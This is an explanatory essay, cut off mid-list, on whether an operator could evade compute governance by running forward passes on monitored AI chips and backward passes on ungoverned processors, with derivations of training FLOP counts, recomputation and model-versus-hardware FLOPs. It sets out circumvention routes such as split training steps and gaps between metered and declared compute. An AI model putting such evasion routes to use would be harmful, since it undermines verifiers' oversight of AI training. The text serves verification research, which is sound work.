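# The backward pass's share of training compute and the limits of moving gradient computation off governed AI chips

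## Governed chips and the two passes of a training step

Compute governance is the attempt to regulate artificial intelligence through the hardware it runs on. It focuses mainly on AI accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 that perform the large matrix multiplications in neural networks much faster than ordinary processors. Some laws already attach duties to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. Proposed treaties would forbid training above a limit, and researchers have published technical work on how to check compliance. The operator is the party that runs the chips, and the verifier is the party that checks compliance. A governed accelerator is an AI chip whose use is monitored, metered or restricted under a law or agreement. Any other processor is ungoverned, including CPUs, gaming graphics cards and undeclared AI chips.

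Training a network alternates between two main calculations. The forward pass computes the network's output from its input. The backward pass works out how each of the network's internal numbers, its weights, should change to improve that output. Running a finished model, known as inference, needs only the forward pass. A verifier therefore has to consider that an operator could keep the forward passes on its governed accelerators and compute the backward passes somewhere else. How much training this split could add depends on how much compute each pass takes and on the baseline used for comparison, which is easy to choose wrongly.

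### Why verifiers care about training

A rack of accelerators looks much the same whatever it is computing. Shavit (2023) pointed out in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* that even where a government knows about the facility, training a model for social benefit and training one for crime use the same hardware and differ at most in code and data. A verifier would first want to know whether the chips are training a model, and then how much computation the run has used in total.

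Total training compute matters because it has tracked what models can do. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. A chip's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it performs per second. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, and its developer must then assess risks and report incidents (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*). By Shavit's figures, a run of almost exactly that size would occupy 314 H100s for a year if every chip ran continuously at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. Chips fall well short of that rate in practice, so real runs need more chips.

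Training is also the easier stage to restrain. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) estimates that training a frontier model takes 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while a single cluster of a few GPUs can run the trained model. The weights of the largest open models fit in about a terabyte, so anyone who holds them can copy them, and a state that deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove it had done so. Barnett favors a regime that prohibits training runs above a compute threshold and gathers AI chips into monitored data centers, but doesn't restrict inference on existing models. Such a regime has to distinguish training from inference.

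The case for watching training has weakened somewhat since 2023. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year, so any compute threshold would have to be lowered over time. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use the size of a training run as a proxy for danger but expect it to become a poor one, because much of the risk may come from later tuning or from inference. *Beyond Training* (2026), which presents a taxonomy of inference-time controls, treats the rationale for watching training as outdated when it says that "for a time, training compute was where capability was made." Still, the thresholds legislators have written apply to training, and most verification proposals start from them.

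### Proposals for checking

Shavit's design was an early attempt at a complete system. At random moments, the chip's firmware would pause the calculation, copy the weights in memory to the operator's storage, and keep a hash of them, a short fingerprint that only those exact weights could produce. The operator would also keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and intermediate checkpoints, and would have to show that the recorded training produces the hashed weights. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, using a registry that tracks chips from the factory to know how many exist. Shavit estimated that, with ten million chips in the world, a 90 percent chance of catching any run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days would require about 232,000 chip inspections a year. That would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy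 Agency employed in 2021.

Shavit says that older chips without the necessary security features, and less efficient training on ordinary processors, put a lower bound on the size of training run that the system can reliably detect.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes tracking compute continuously instead of taking occasional snapshots. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, "guarantee" processor that can read everything entering and leaving the chip. When the chip produces an intermediate result, the guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt stating how many FLOP went into it, and the next chip adds its own work to the total. Adding up the receipts back to the random numbers from which training began gives the compute used to produce a finished model. A companion volume, *Technical Options for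 Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), considers building the system with modified chips, retrofits or repurposed network hardware. Computation done elsewhere could still enter the system without a receipt, hidden in supposed training data, which matters directly for a split training step. Petrie and colleagues think this problem is probably solvable.

Two surveys cover these designs along with alternatives. In one, Scher and Thiergart describe several ways to show that known chips are not taking part in a large training run. An operator could keep a register of its workloads and let a trusted data center re-run a sample of them, or inspectors could classify workloads from outside measurements such as power draw. A third option is to wire chips into pods of, say, 128, with enough outside bandwidth for text but too little for the large volumes of data exchanged in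 training. They would exclude most CPUs, and most GPUs not meant for data centers, from monitoring, so some processors would be ungoverned by design even under a strict agreement.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the verifier's job into checking that declared uses of large-scale compute are what the operator claims, and checking that no undeclared uses exist. The second task relies on compute accounting, which rules out a hidden run on the known chips if the declared workloads add up to their full capacity. The paper describes six largely independent layers of evidence, from security features inside chips, network taps and power sensors to whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. A training step split between governed and ungoverned hardware involves both tasks, because the accounting covers the chips that run the forward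 passes but may miss those that run the backward passes.

### What exists in December 2026

Current rules rely on training compute figures that operators report themselves. Ansari compared the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that none had an independent technical way to confirm those figures. The American reporting requirement, part of Executive Order 14110, lapsed when the order was revoked in January 2025. US export controls restrict who may buy advanced chips but include no way to check how buyers use them.

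Congress is closer to regulating where chips are than what they compute. The Chip Security Act, one of three chip-security bills under consideration for the annual defense act, would require exported chips to have some way of showing that they haven't been diverted. Either periodic audits or location signals would be enough, according to Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026). An industry association called the bill's tracking mandates potentially infeasible, but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia's representatives privately told him the company could build the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill is a response to smuggling, and Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026) reports an estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached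 China illegally in 2024 and 2025. Those chips presumably have many owners, but they show that ungoverned processors can include first-rate AI hardware.

Researchers have built prototypes that recognize training. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded 930 five-second traces from 17 language models and 25 non-AI workloads. Their classifier, tested only on that chip, distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97 percent accuracy on models absent from its training data. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, built a classifier that uses the readings a chip reports about itself.

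The more ambitious hardware exists only as proposals. Ansari rates tamper-resistant on-chip metering of FLOP as still needing research, and cites an estimate of 18 months to 4 years for development plus another 4 years for wide deployment. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to circumvent both the on-chip and the off-chip layers until that research makes substantial progress. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes in the survey *Recent work on AI workload verification* that with today's tools, a treaty to pause training would probably mean shutting data centers down. As of November 24, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, were still exploring what US-Chinese cooperation on verification might make possible.

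### One training step, by hand

A network with two layers and one weight in each can show what each stage of training needs from the one before. The weights are w₁ = 0.5 and w₂ = 3, the input is x = 2, and the correct output is 1.

In the forward pass, the first layer multiplies the input by its weight, 0.5 × 2 = 1. It then applies a nonlinear rule, which here keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The result, h = 1, is an activation, an intermediate value that the second layer takes as its input. The second layer computes the network's output, y = w₂h = 3. The forward pass needs only the input and the current weights, and inference stops here.

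Training then computes the loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse. This requires both the finished output and the correct answer. If the output is 3 and the correct answer is 1, for example, half the squared error is ½(3 − 1)² = 2. (A language model's loss instead depends on how much probability the model gave to the word that came next.) In the squared-error example, the loss's slope with respect to the output is 3 − 1 = 2, and the backward pass starts from that slope.

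The backward pass visits the layers in reverse order. At the second layer it performs two multiplications:

- The slope times the stored activation, 2 × h = 2, is the weight gradient. It measures how fast the loss rises as w₂ rises.
- The slope times the weight, 2 × w₂ = 6, is the input gradient. It measures how fast the loss rises as h rises, and the layer below needs it.

The first layer's nonlinear rule passes the 6 back unchanged because its input was positive. Multiplying the 6 by x gives the weight gradient for w₁, 6 × 2 = 12. The backward pass can end there because the first layer's input is data, which training does not change.

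The optimizer update then moves each weight a small distance against its gradient. With a step size of 0.01, w₂ becomes 3 − 0.02 = 2.98 and w₁ becomes 0.5 − 0.12 = 0.38. A second forward pass with these weights gives an output of about 2.26 and a loss of about 0.80, down from 2.

The backward pass cannot begin until the forward pass has produced an output, and it needs both the weights and the activations from the forward pass. Each layer can compute its gradients only after it receives the input gradient from the layer above. The update requires the weight gradients, and the next forward pass usually requires the updated weights. If the two passes run on different machines, the activations have to be sent to the machines running the backward pass, and the updated weights have to be sent to those running the forward pass.

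In a real network, w₁ and w₂ are matrices W₁ and W₂ with millions or billions of entries, but the calculation has the same structure. If δ is the slope of the loss at a layer's output, h the layer's input and W its weights, the weight gradient is δhᵀ and the input gradient is Wᵀδ. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each training step averages the gradients over a large batch of tokens. The compute for either pass grows with N times D, where N is the number of parameters (weights) the model uses for each token and D is the number of tokens in training. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. The optimizer runs once per batch rather than once per token, so its share of the FLOP is small.

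### The question, and what to measure against

Suppose an operator has governed accelerators, on which the rules permit inference but no large training run, and some ungoverned processors. Working alone, the ungoverned processors can complete training steps on some number of tokens per day. If the governed accelerators do every forward pass, the ungoverned processors do only the backward passes and updates, so they can process more tokens per day. What multiple of the original number can they process?

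The gain limit is the highest value that multiple can take. Finding it requires assuming that governed forward passes are free to the operator and never run short, and that moving activations and weights between the two sets of machines takes no time. These assumptions all favor the operator, so a real arrangement would gain less.

Measuring against the combined hardware would count idle capacity as training. If an operator has 10,000 governed accelerators and 1,000 ungoverned chips of the same speed, only the 1,000 can run the backward pass that each token needs in a forbidden run. Once the governed accelerators deliver forward passes as fast as the ungoverned chips can use them, adding more governed accelerators doesn't speed up training.

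Monitoring does not reach the ungoverned processors, which could train a model slowly even if the operator owned no governed accelerators. This is the floor Shavit described, and a verifier of governed accelerators needs to know how far the forward passes raise it. If the gain limit were 10, an operator with 1,000 undeclared chips would pose the same problem as one with 10,000 and no governed accelerators, and permitting unmetered forward passes would be a serious loophole in the agreement. If the limit were close to 1, the undeclared chips would matter for what they could do alone, and the verifier's effort would be better spent on finding them.

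## Why the backward pass costs twice as much as the forward pass

In the two-weight network, the forward pass needed one multiplication at w₂ and the backward pass needed two. A large network repeats this pattern billions of times, so the backward pass accounts for about two thirds of the operations in an ordinary training step.

### One matrix, three multiplications

Most of a language model's computation takes place in linear layers, which have the form Y = XW. X has one row of n numbers for each of t tokens, and the weights W form an n × m grid, so Y has t rows and m columns. Each entry of Y is a sum of n products, which takes n multiplications and about n additions. Y has tm entries, so the forward pass through the layer takes about 2tnm FLOP. W contains nm weights, so this is about 2 FLOP per weight per token.

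In the backward pass, the layer receives a grid G from the layer above. G has the same shape as Y and gives the slope of the loss with respect to each entry of Y. The layer then computes two products (the raised T means that rows and columns change places):

- The input gradient is GWᵀ. It multiplies a t × m grid by an m × n grid, which costs 2tmn FLOP.
- The weight gradient is XᵀG. It multiplies an n × t grid by a t × m grid, which costs 2ntm FLOP.

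The number of operations needed to multiply two matrices depends only on the product of the three dimensions involved. All three multiplications use the dimensions t, n and m, in different orders, so each takes 2tnm FLOP and the two in the backward pass take 4tnm. The chapter "All the Transformer Math You Need to Know" in the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model* derives the ratio the same way. For an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, which has 67 million weights, the forward pass takes 134 million FLOP per token and the backward pass takes 268 million.

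Averaging the gradient over a batch adds almost no compute, because the matrix multiplication that produces the weight gradient, XᵀG, already sums over the t tokens.

The two halves of the backward pass are separate computations. The layer below needs the input gradient immediately, but nothing needs the weight gradient until the optimizer runs. In *Zero Bubble Pipeline Parallelism*, Qi, Wan and colleagues (2024) split a model's layers across several GPUs and postponed the weight gradients to times when a GPU would otherwise have been idle. Their training runs did the same amount of computation but processed up to 23 percent more data per second than a standard schedule with similar memory use.

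### From one layer to a whole run

Across all layers of a model with N parameters, the forward pass takes 2N FLOP per token and the backward pass takes 4N, for a total of 6N. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND FLOP.

The rule became standard through *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study of how a model's performance improves with its size, data and compute. Kaplan and colleagues calculated the forward pass's compute from the matrix multiplications in a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, and took the backward pass to need approximately twice as much. The rule has stayed in use, and Farhadi and Pratt (2026) taught it in a University of Washington lecture that March by counting the operations for a single parameter.

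Take a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

| Part of the training step | FLOP per token | FLOP over the whole run |
|---|---|---|
| Forward pass | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Input gradients | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Weight gradients | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Total | 4.2 × 10¹¹ | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

The backward pass accounts for 4.2 × 10²⁴ of the training run's 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The total is 63 percent of the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. If each H100 ran without interruption at Shavit's idealized rate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the whole run would occupy about 200 H100s for a year, and the backward pass alone would occupy about 133.

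Two counting conventions can change such totals. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* warns that some authors and measuring tools count a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one operation, which halves every figure. Studies also differ in which parameters they include in N. Kaplan and colleagues left out the embeddings, the table that turns each token into a list of numbers, while DeepMind's later "Chinchilla" study counted all parameters, as *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains. Looking up a row in the input table takes no arithmetic, but at the output end the model multiplies by a matrix of similar size to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary.

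Whether to count the vocabulary matrices as parameters matters a lot in small models. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) reports that the two matrices made up 15 to 67 percent of all parameters in the models it studied. In a model the size of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, a width of 12,288 and a vocabulary of about 51,000 tokens, each matrix is only about 0.4 percent of the total. The choice has little effect on the 2-to-1 ratio, since the output matrix needs the same three multiplications as any other.

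### Attention

Some of a transformer's matrix multiplications involve no weights, so a count based on N leaves them out. They occur in attention, the mechanism that lets each token draw on other tokens in the sequence. An attention layer computes a query, a key and a value for every token, each of which is a list of numbers. It multiplies queries by keys to get a score for each pair of tokens, then uses the scores to take a weighted average of the values.

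*Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues, 2022) itemizes the forward pass of one layer. Here B is the number of sequences in the batch, s is the number of tokens in each sequence, and h is the width of the model, the number of values that represent each token between layers.

| Operation | Forward FLOP |
|---|---|
| Computing queries, keys and values | 6Bsh² |
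| Scoring pairs of tokens | 2Bs²h |
| Averaging the values | 2Bs²h |
| Output projection | 2Bsh² |
| Feed-forward network | 16Bsh² |
| Total | 24Bsh² + 4Bs²h |

The first term of the total follows the familiar rule of two floating-point operations per weight per token. The layer has 12h² weights and processes Bs tokens, so the term is 2 × 12h² × Bs = 24Bsh². The second term comes from attention and grows with the square of the sequence length.

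The backward pass also takes twice as much work as the forward pass for scoring, but for a slightly different reason. Scoring multiplies one grid of activations by another, and backpropagation to the layers below requires gradients for both grids. Each gradient takes one multiplication of the same size as the original. Because neither grid consists of weights, all of this work goes into input gradients. Qi and colleagues count 24Bsh² + 8Bs²h operations for a layer's input gradients and 24Bsh² for its weight gradients, for a total of exactly twice the forward pass.

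For a model with L layers and a vocabulary of v tokens, Korthikanti and colleagues get a total of

72BLsh² × (1 + s/6h + v/12hL)

for the forward and backward passes together. The first fraction is the addition for attention and the second is the addition for the output matrix. With GPT-3's 96 layers and sequences of 2,048 tokens, attention adds 2.8 percent and the output matrix 0.4 percent.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) describes attention as the only sizable source of error in 6ND, and notes that later counts assign attention twice as many FLOP as Kaplan and colleagues did. The lower figure happens to match what an efficient program would execute in a typical language model, where each token can draw only on earlier ones, so the program can skip about half of the token pairs.

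Long sequences make the error in 6ND much larger. For models whose feed-forward network has three matrices instead of two, as many recent ones do, How To Scale Your Model says attention adds s/8h of the 6ND estimate. A model 8,192 wide would use as much compute on attention as on everything else at sequences of about 65,000 tokens, and 6ND would give half the true total. If the 70-billion-parameter model above had that width and trained on sequences of 8,192 tokens, attention would add an eighth, bringing the run to about 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP and its backward pass to about 4.7 × 10²⁴. A verifier who relies on 6ND could badly underestimate the compute of a run with long sequences, but would still have the right split between the two passes.

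### Mixture-of-experts models

Many large models now use a mixture of experts. Each layer has a set of feed-forward networks, called experts, instead of just one, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Adding experts increases the number of parameters but doesn't much change how many each token uses.

In a mixture-of-experts model, an expert that doesn't process a token has no influence on the output for that token, so the token contributes nothing to the gradient of that expert's weights. The backward pass therefore goes through the same experts as the forward pass, with two multiplications for each one in the forward pass. The formula 6ND still works as long as N counts only the parameters used per token. Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them per token. Training it takes about 1.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP per token,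 a tenth of what a model that used all 30 billion would take.

### The optimizer update

The optimizer update takes so little compute because it happens once per batch. In an Epoch AI analysis, Marius Hobbhahn and Jaime Sevilla count 2 FLOP per parameter for plain gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by a step size and adds the result to the weight. Adam, a widely used optimizer that also keeps running averages of past gradients, takes about 18 FLOP per parameter.

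With batches of 4 million tokens, the forward and backward passes take 6 × 4 million = 24 million FLOP per parameter at each step. Adam's update takes 18, less than a millionth of the step's compute. In the 70-billion-parameter run, about 3.75 million updates would take 4.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP in total. The update's share is larger in a mixture-of-experts model, because the optimizer updates every expert while each token uses only a few. With Qwen3-30B-A3B's proportions, the share is about ten times larger, which is still less than a thousandth of a percent.

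These figures cover only arithmetic. The update also has to read and write every weight and its running averages, so it can take a larger share of the time than of the FLOP.

### When the ratio is not two

The weight update adds significant compute only when batches are very small. If an operator updated the weights after every token, plain gradient descent would add 2 FLOP per parameter to the backward pass's 4, while the forward pass takes 2. Counting the update as part of the backward pass, the ratio of backward to forward compute would be 3 to 1, or 11 to 1 with Adam. But at 300 tokens per batch, Adam's update takes only 1 percent as much compute as the two passes together, and batches in large training runs contain thousands of times more tokens.

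The first layer lowers the ratio. Its input is data, so it needs no input gradient, and its backward pass takes the same compute as its forward pass. In a network of L equal layers, the overall ratio is 2 − 1/L, or 1.99 for 96 layers. This matters only when the first layer accounts for most of the compute, as in one of Epoch AI's test networks, which feeds the 150,528 numbers of a color image into a layer of 4,096 units and has 99.9 percent of its weights there. It has little effect on language models, because their first step is the embedding lookup, which uses no FLOP, and training the embedding table requires an input gradient from the first transformer layer.

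Both exceptions are negligible for large language models, but frozen weights can matter. Developers often adapt a finished model by training only some of its weights, or a small set of added ones, and leaving the rest unchanged, or "frozen". A frozen matrix doesn't need a weight gradient. It usually still needs an input gradient, because the gradients of trainable weights in earlier layers depend on it.

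The most common such method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It freezes each weight matrix, adds to it the product of two thin matrices, and trains only the thin ones. For a square matrix of width h and thin matrices of width R, Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* counts 3h² multiply-adds per token for ordinary training and 2h² + 6hR for LoRA. With h = 8,192 and R = 16, LoRA needs 67 percent as many operations as ordinary training. Nearly all of the saving comes from the backward pass, which then needs about as many operations as the forward pass. In *First-Order LoRA Training with Phone NPUs*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained language models on phones. Freezing removed the weight gradients and the optimizer's records for the large matrices, but each matrix still required its forward multiplication and an equally large one for the input gradient.

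Between full training and LoRA, the ratio of backward to forward compute falls smoothly as fewer weights are trained. *Partial Parameter Updates for Efficient Distributed Training* (2025) describes a method in which each machine updates only part of the model. Each machine still computes all the input gradients, but the compute for weight gradients shrinks in proportion to the part it trains. If a fraction f of the weights is trained, spread evenly through the layers, the ratio is about 1 + f, so training a quarter of the weights gives 1.25 to 1.

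The backward pass also takes less compute when all the trained weights are near the output, because it can stop at the lowest layer that trains. In an 80-layer model with only the top eight layers training, eight layers need weight gradients and seven need input gradients, so the backward pass takes about a fifth as much compute as the forward pass. Long sequences raise the ratio of backward to forward compute, because attention's backward work consists entirely of input gradients. In Qi and colleagues' formula, that ratio for a frozen layer is (24h + 8s) to (24h + 4s), where h is the width and s is the sequence length. It reaches 1.5 to 1 when s is six times h.

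Frozen weights are therefore the exception a verifier should take most seriously. But an operator probably couldn't build a frontier model from scratch this way, so 2 to 1 remains the right figure for pretraining, the initial training on trillions of tokens. In Thinking Machines' experiments, LoRA matched full training in reinforcement learning and on small and medium-sized sets of examples, but it learned less efficiently once the data exceeded what its thin matrices could hold. Thinking Machines also says it is generally agreed that LoRA does worse in settings resembling pretraining.

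### What theory guarantees about gradients

The counts above describe the usual way of computing gradients in the usual kinds of layers. A more general theorem applies to any function that a program can compute from simple operations, but it gives an upper bound on the computation a gradient requires, and a verifier would want a lower bound.

The theorem answers a problem that looks much harder than it is. To learn how the loss depends on each of n weights, one could change one weight slightly, run the program again, and repeat for every weight. That takes n + 1 runs, or 70 billion forward passes for the model in the example. The theorem guarantees that a program can instead compute all n slopes, together with the function itself, for at most a fixed multiple of the cost of one run, however large n is. *How to Look Inside the Black Box* (2026), a survey of the mathematician Yurii Nesterov's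 work, gives a proof that runs roughly as follows:

1. Write the program as a list of elementary operations, such as additions, multiplications and exponentials, each with only a few inputs.
2. Run the list forward and keep every intermediate result.
3. Go through the list from the end to the beginning. At each operation, multiply the slope of its result by the operation's own derivative, and add the answer to the slope of each input.

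Step 3 handles each link between an operation and one of its inputs once, and each link takes a fixed number of operations. The backward sweep therefore takes at most a constant times as many operations as the forward run. The constant depends only on which elementary operations the program may use. Backpropagation, the standard way to train neural networks, is this procedure applied to a network's loss.

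Bert Speelpenning's example of a product of 1,000 numbers shows how much this saves. Computing the product takes 999 multiplications. Computing each of the 1,000 slopes separately, as a product of the other 999 numbers, would take nearly a million. The backward sweep needs about 2,000, because each multiplication in the original calculation has two inputs and the sweep does one multiplication to find the slope for each. A linear layer's backward pass also takes twice as many multiplications as its forward pass, because each forward multiplication has an activation and a weight as inputs, and training needs a slope for both.

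Several people found versions of the result independently. Walter Baur and Volker Strassen published theirs in 1983, and K. V. Kim, Nesterov and B. V. Cherkassky established it in the Soviet Union at about the same time. *Differentiable Programming for Differential Equations* (2024) traces the observation to Philip Wolfe in 1982 and the name "cheap gradient principle" to Andreas Griewank, who developed the theory further. In practice, a full gradient often takes about 4 to 5 times as much computation as the function itself, according to *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026). A single multiplication, for example, can require five operations in total: one in the forward pass, then two multiplications and up to two additions in the backward pass. A training step takes less, at three times the computation of its forward pass.

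The cheap gradient principle sets no minimum on the compute a gradient needs. For example, adding up 1,000 numbers takes 999 additions, but the derivative of the sum with respect to each number is 1, which takes no arithmetic. A verifier would want proof that no operator could reduce the backward pass's compute below some minimum, and the principle can't be used to prove that. The 2-to-1 ratio arises because today's networks consist mainly of matrix multiplications whose two inputs both need gradients. A faster way to multiply matrices would probably not change the ratio much, since both passes use multiplications with the same dimensions. Methods that need fewer gradients, such as LoRA, can change it a great deal.

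The theorem also assumes that the intermediate results from step 2 are still available in step 3. In a large model, these results can take up far more memory than the weights. Many training runs therefore discard some of them and recompute them during the backward pass, which adds operations that are not included in 6ND.

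## How activation recomputation adds to the count

Activation recomputation, or checkpointing, means discarding activations and computing them again during the backward pass. Full recomputation repeats the entire forward pass, so a run takes about 8ND FLOP instead of 6ND. It also greatly reduces the data that machines would have to exchange if an operator computed gradients away from its governed accelerators.

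### Why activations fill the memory

Only one of a linear layer's two gradients, the weight gradient XᵀG, requires the layer's input X. But backpropagating through nonlinear functions and attention requires additional values from the forward pass.

The forward pass computes the first layer's activations first, and the backward pass uses them last, so they occupy memory for almost the whole training step. Inference avoids most of this storage because the program can overwrite most of a layer's activations once the next layer has used them. Griewank (2012) points out in *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* that the simplest way to compute gradients backward stores something for every operation in the original calculation. Memory use therefore grows with the amount of computation.

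For one transformer layer, Korthikanti and colleagues put the memory at

sbh × (34 + 5as/h) bytes

where b is the number of sequences in the batch, a is the number of attention heads, and s and h are again the sequence length and the model's width. (Each layer runs several copies of attention side by side, and each copy is a head.) Dividing by the sb tokens gives 34h + 5as bytes per token:

| What the layer stores | Bytes per token |
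|---|---|
| Inputs to two normalization steps | 4h |
| Shared input for queries, keys and values | 2h |
| Queries, keys and values | 6h |
| Attention weights, before and after dropout, with the dropout mask | 5as |
| Input to the output projection | 2h |
| Input to the first feed-forward matrix | 2h |
| Input to the nonlinear function | 8h |
| Input to the second feed-forward matrix | 8h |
| Two other dropout masks | 2h |
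| Total | 34h + 5as |

Most entries count 2 bytes per stored number. The two 8h entries come from the feed-forward network, which is four times as wide in the middle as the rest of the model. Dropout sets random values to zero during training, and its mask uses 1 byte per value to record which ones. The attention entry is large because every head gives every token a weight for each of the s tokens in the sequence, and the layer stores 5 bytes per weight.

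GPT-3 has 96 attention heads and a width of 12,288, so 5as equals 80h for sequences of 2,048 tokens. Each token's activations then take up 114h bytes per layer, or about 134 MB over 96 layers. A single sequence needs 275 GB, more than three times the memory of each 80 GB Nvidia A100 chip that Korthikanti and colleagues used.

Spreading the layers over several chips in a pipeline doesn't reduce the activation memory needed on the chip that holds the first layers. To keep the other chips busy, it has to start on new data before gradients for the earlier data come back. Korthikanti and colleagues calculate that in a common schedule, this chip stores as many activations as if it held every layer.

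Activations still take up the most memory in recent models. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), a guide to Nvidia's training software, breaks down the memory needed to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese mixture-of-experts model, on 256 GPUs. Each GPU would need 199.5 GB, including 131 GB for activations, while an H100 has 80 GB.

However, FlashAttention, a widely used program that computes attention in small blocks without storing the full grid of attention weights, has mostly eliminated the attention term. *SlackSwap* (2026) gives 34 bytes per token per unit of width for a GPT-style layer with FlashAttention, the same as the first term of the 2022 formula. For Llama-405B, Meta's largest open model of 2024, the Megatron Core guide lists about 5,575 GB of activations for a sequence of 8,000 tokens, which matches the formula with its attention term. Without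 that term, the formula gives about 535 GB, roughly a tenth as much.

### Repeating the whole forward pass

In full recomputation, the program keeps only the input to each layer:

1. During the forward pass, it runs each layer, stores the layer's input and discards the layer's other intermediate results.
2. It computes the loss from the final output as usual.
3. Starting with the last layer, it takes the stored input and runs the layer forward again, this time keeping all the intermediate results.
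4. It computes the layer's weight and input gradients, discards the intermediate results, and moves down to the next layer with the new input gradient.

The rerun uses the same weights and dropout masks as the original forward pass, so the gradients are the same apart from rounding. In the two-weight network, the program would discard h = 1 and later recover it by multiplying w₁ by x again.

The rerun adds 2N FLOP per token, which raises the total over D tokens by a third, from 6ND to 8ND. The proportion stays the same with long sequences because the rerun repeats attention too. In the example with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the run grows from 6.3 × 10²⁴ to 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Korthikanti and colleagues observed a 30 to 40 percent increase in running time in practice.

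A program can bring the total somewhat below 8ND by stopping each rerun before the layer's last matrix multiplication. The backward pass never uses that multiplication's output, and the program has already stored the next layer's input. In a GPT-style layer, that multiplication accounts for a third of the forward operations on weights, so skipping it would bring the total to about 7.3ND.

The idea is older than deep learning. Griewank credits Charles Bennett with foreshadowing it in 1973, in work on running Turing machines backward. Checkpoints are saved states from which a program can restart its forward calculation. In *Optimal program execution reversal*, Griewank and Walther worked out where to place them to minimize the number of checkpoints and repeats.

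Chen, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Training Deep Nets with Sublinear Memory Cost*, applied the method to neural networks in general. They divide a network of n equal layers into k segments and store only the values passed between segments. Memory is then proportional to k + n/k, where k represents the stored values and n/k represents the full activations of the segment being rerun. This sum is smallest when k is the square root of n. A 100-layer network split into 10 segments would hold about 20 layers' worth of results instead of 100, with one extra forward pass. In their experiments, the memory for a 1,000-layer image network fell from 48 GB to 7 GB. Splitting the segments recursively reduces memory to the order of log n, but the program then repeats parts of the forward pass many times. Training compute can therefore exceed 8ND, although one rerun is usually enough.

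Transformers change the best spacing because a layer's input takes up only 2h of the 34h bytes per token that its activations need. *Performance Modeling and Workload Analysis of Distributed Large Language Model Training* (Kundu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for peak memory that accounts for this difference. In an 80-layer model, storing every layer's input gives a peak of 192h bytes per token, storing every second layer's gives 144h, and storing every fourth layer's gives 168h. All three require about the same extra forward pass.

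### Model FLOPs and hardware FLOPs

Two correct counts of the same run can differ when the run uses recomputation. Model FLOPs are the operations one forward and one backward pass require, about 6ND for the run. Hardware FLOPs are the operations the chips execute, up to about 8ND with full recomputation. If a program repeats a fraction r of the forward pass, the hardware count is (6 + 2r)ND.

A verifier who calculates compute from an operator's declared parameter and token counts gets model FLOPs, whereas a meter inside the chip would count hardware FLOPs. In the 70-billion-parameter run, the two counts would differ by 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOPs even if the operator reported everything accurately. A run that needs 8 × 10²⁴ model FLOPs would execute about 1.07 × 10²⁵ hardware FLOPs with full recomputation, so whoever sets a limit of 10²⁵ has to specify which count it applies to.

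Engineers divide each count by the running time and the chips' peak speed to get two measures of efficiency. Model FLOPs utilization, or MFU, is the share of the hardware's capacity used for operations that training requires. Hardware FLOPs utilization, or HFU, also counts repeated operations. With full recomputation, a run with an HFU of 60 percent has an MFU of 45 percent. A verifier who knows the number of chips, their peak speed and the length of a run can estimate its model FLOPs from the MFU. Using the HFU instead would overstate them by a third in this example.

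### Repeating only part of it

Korthikanti and colleagues argued that most of the repeated work was unnecessary. The attention activations, listed as 5as in the memory table, take up a lot of memory but need few operations to recompute. Selective recomputation therefore discards only those activations and recovers them by scoring the token pairs and averaging the value vectors again. For GPT-3, this removes 80h of the 114h bytes per token in each layer, or 70 percent.

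The paper's appendix gives the ratio of hardware to model FLOPs under this method as about 1 + s/6h. That would mean 2.7 percent more operations for GPT-3 and 1.6 percent more for MT-NLG, a model with 530 billion parameters. But the paper's own operation counts give figures only a third as large:

- A layer's forward and backward passes together take 72h² + 12sh FLOP per token.
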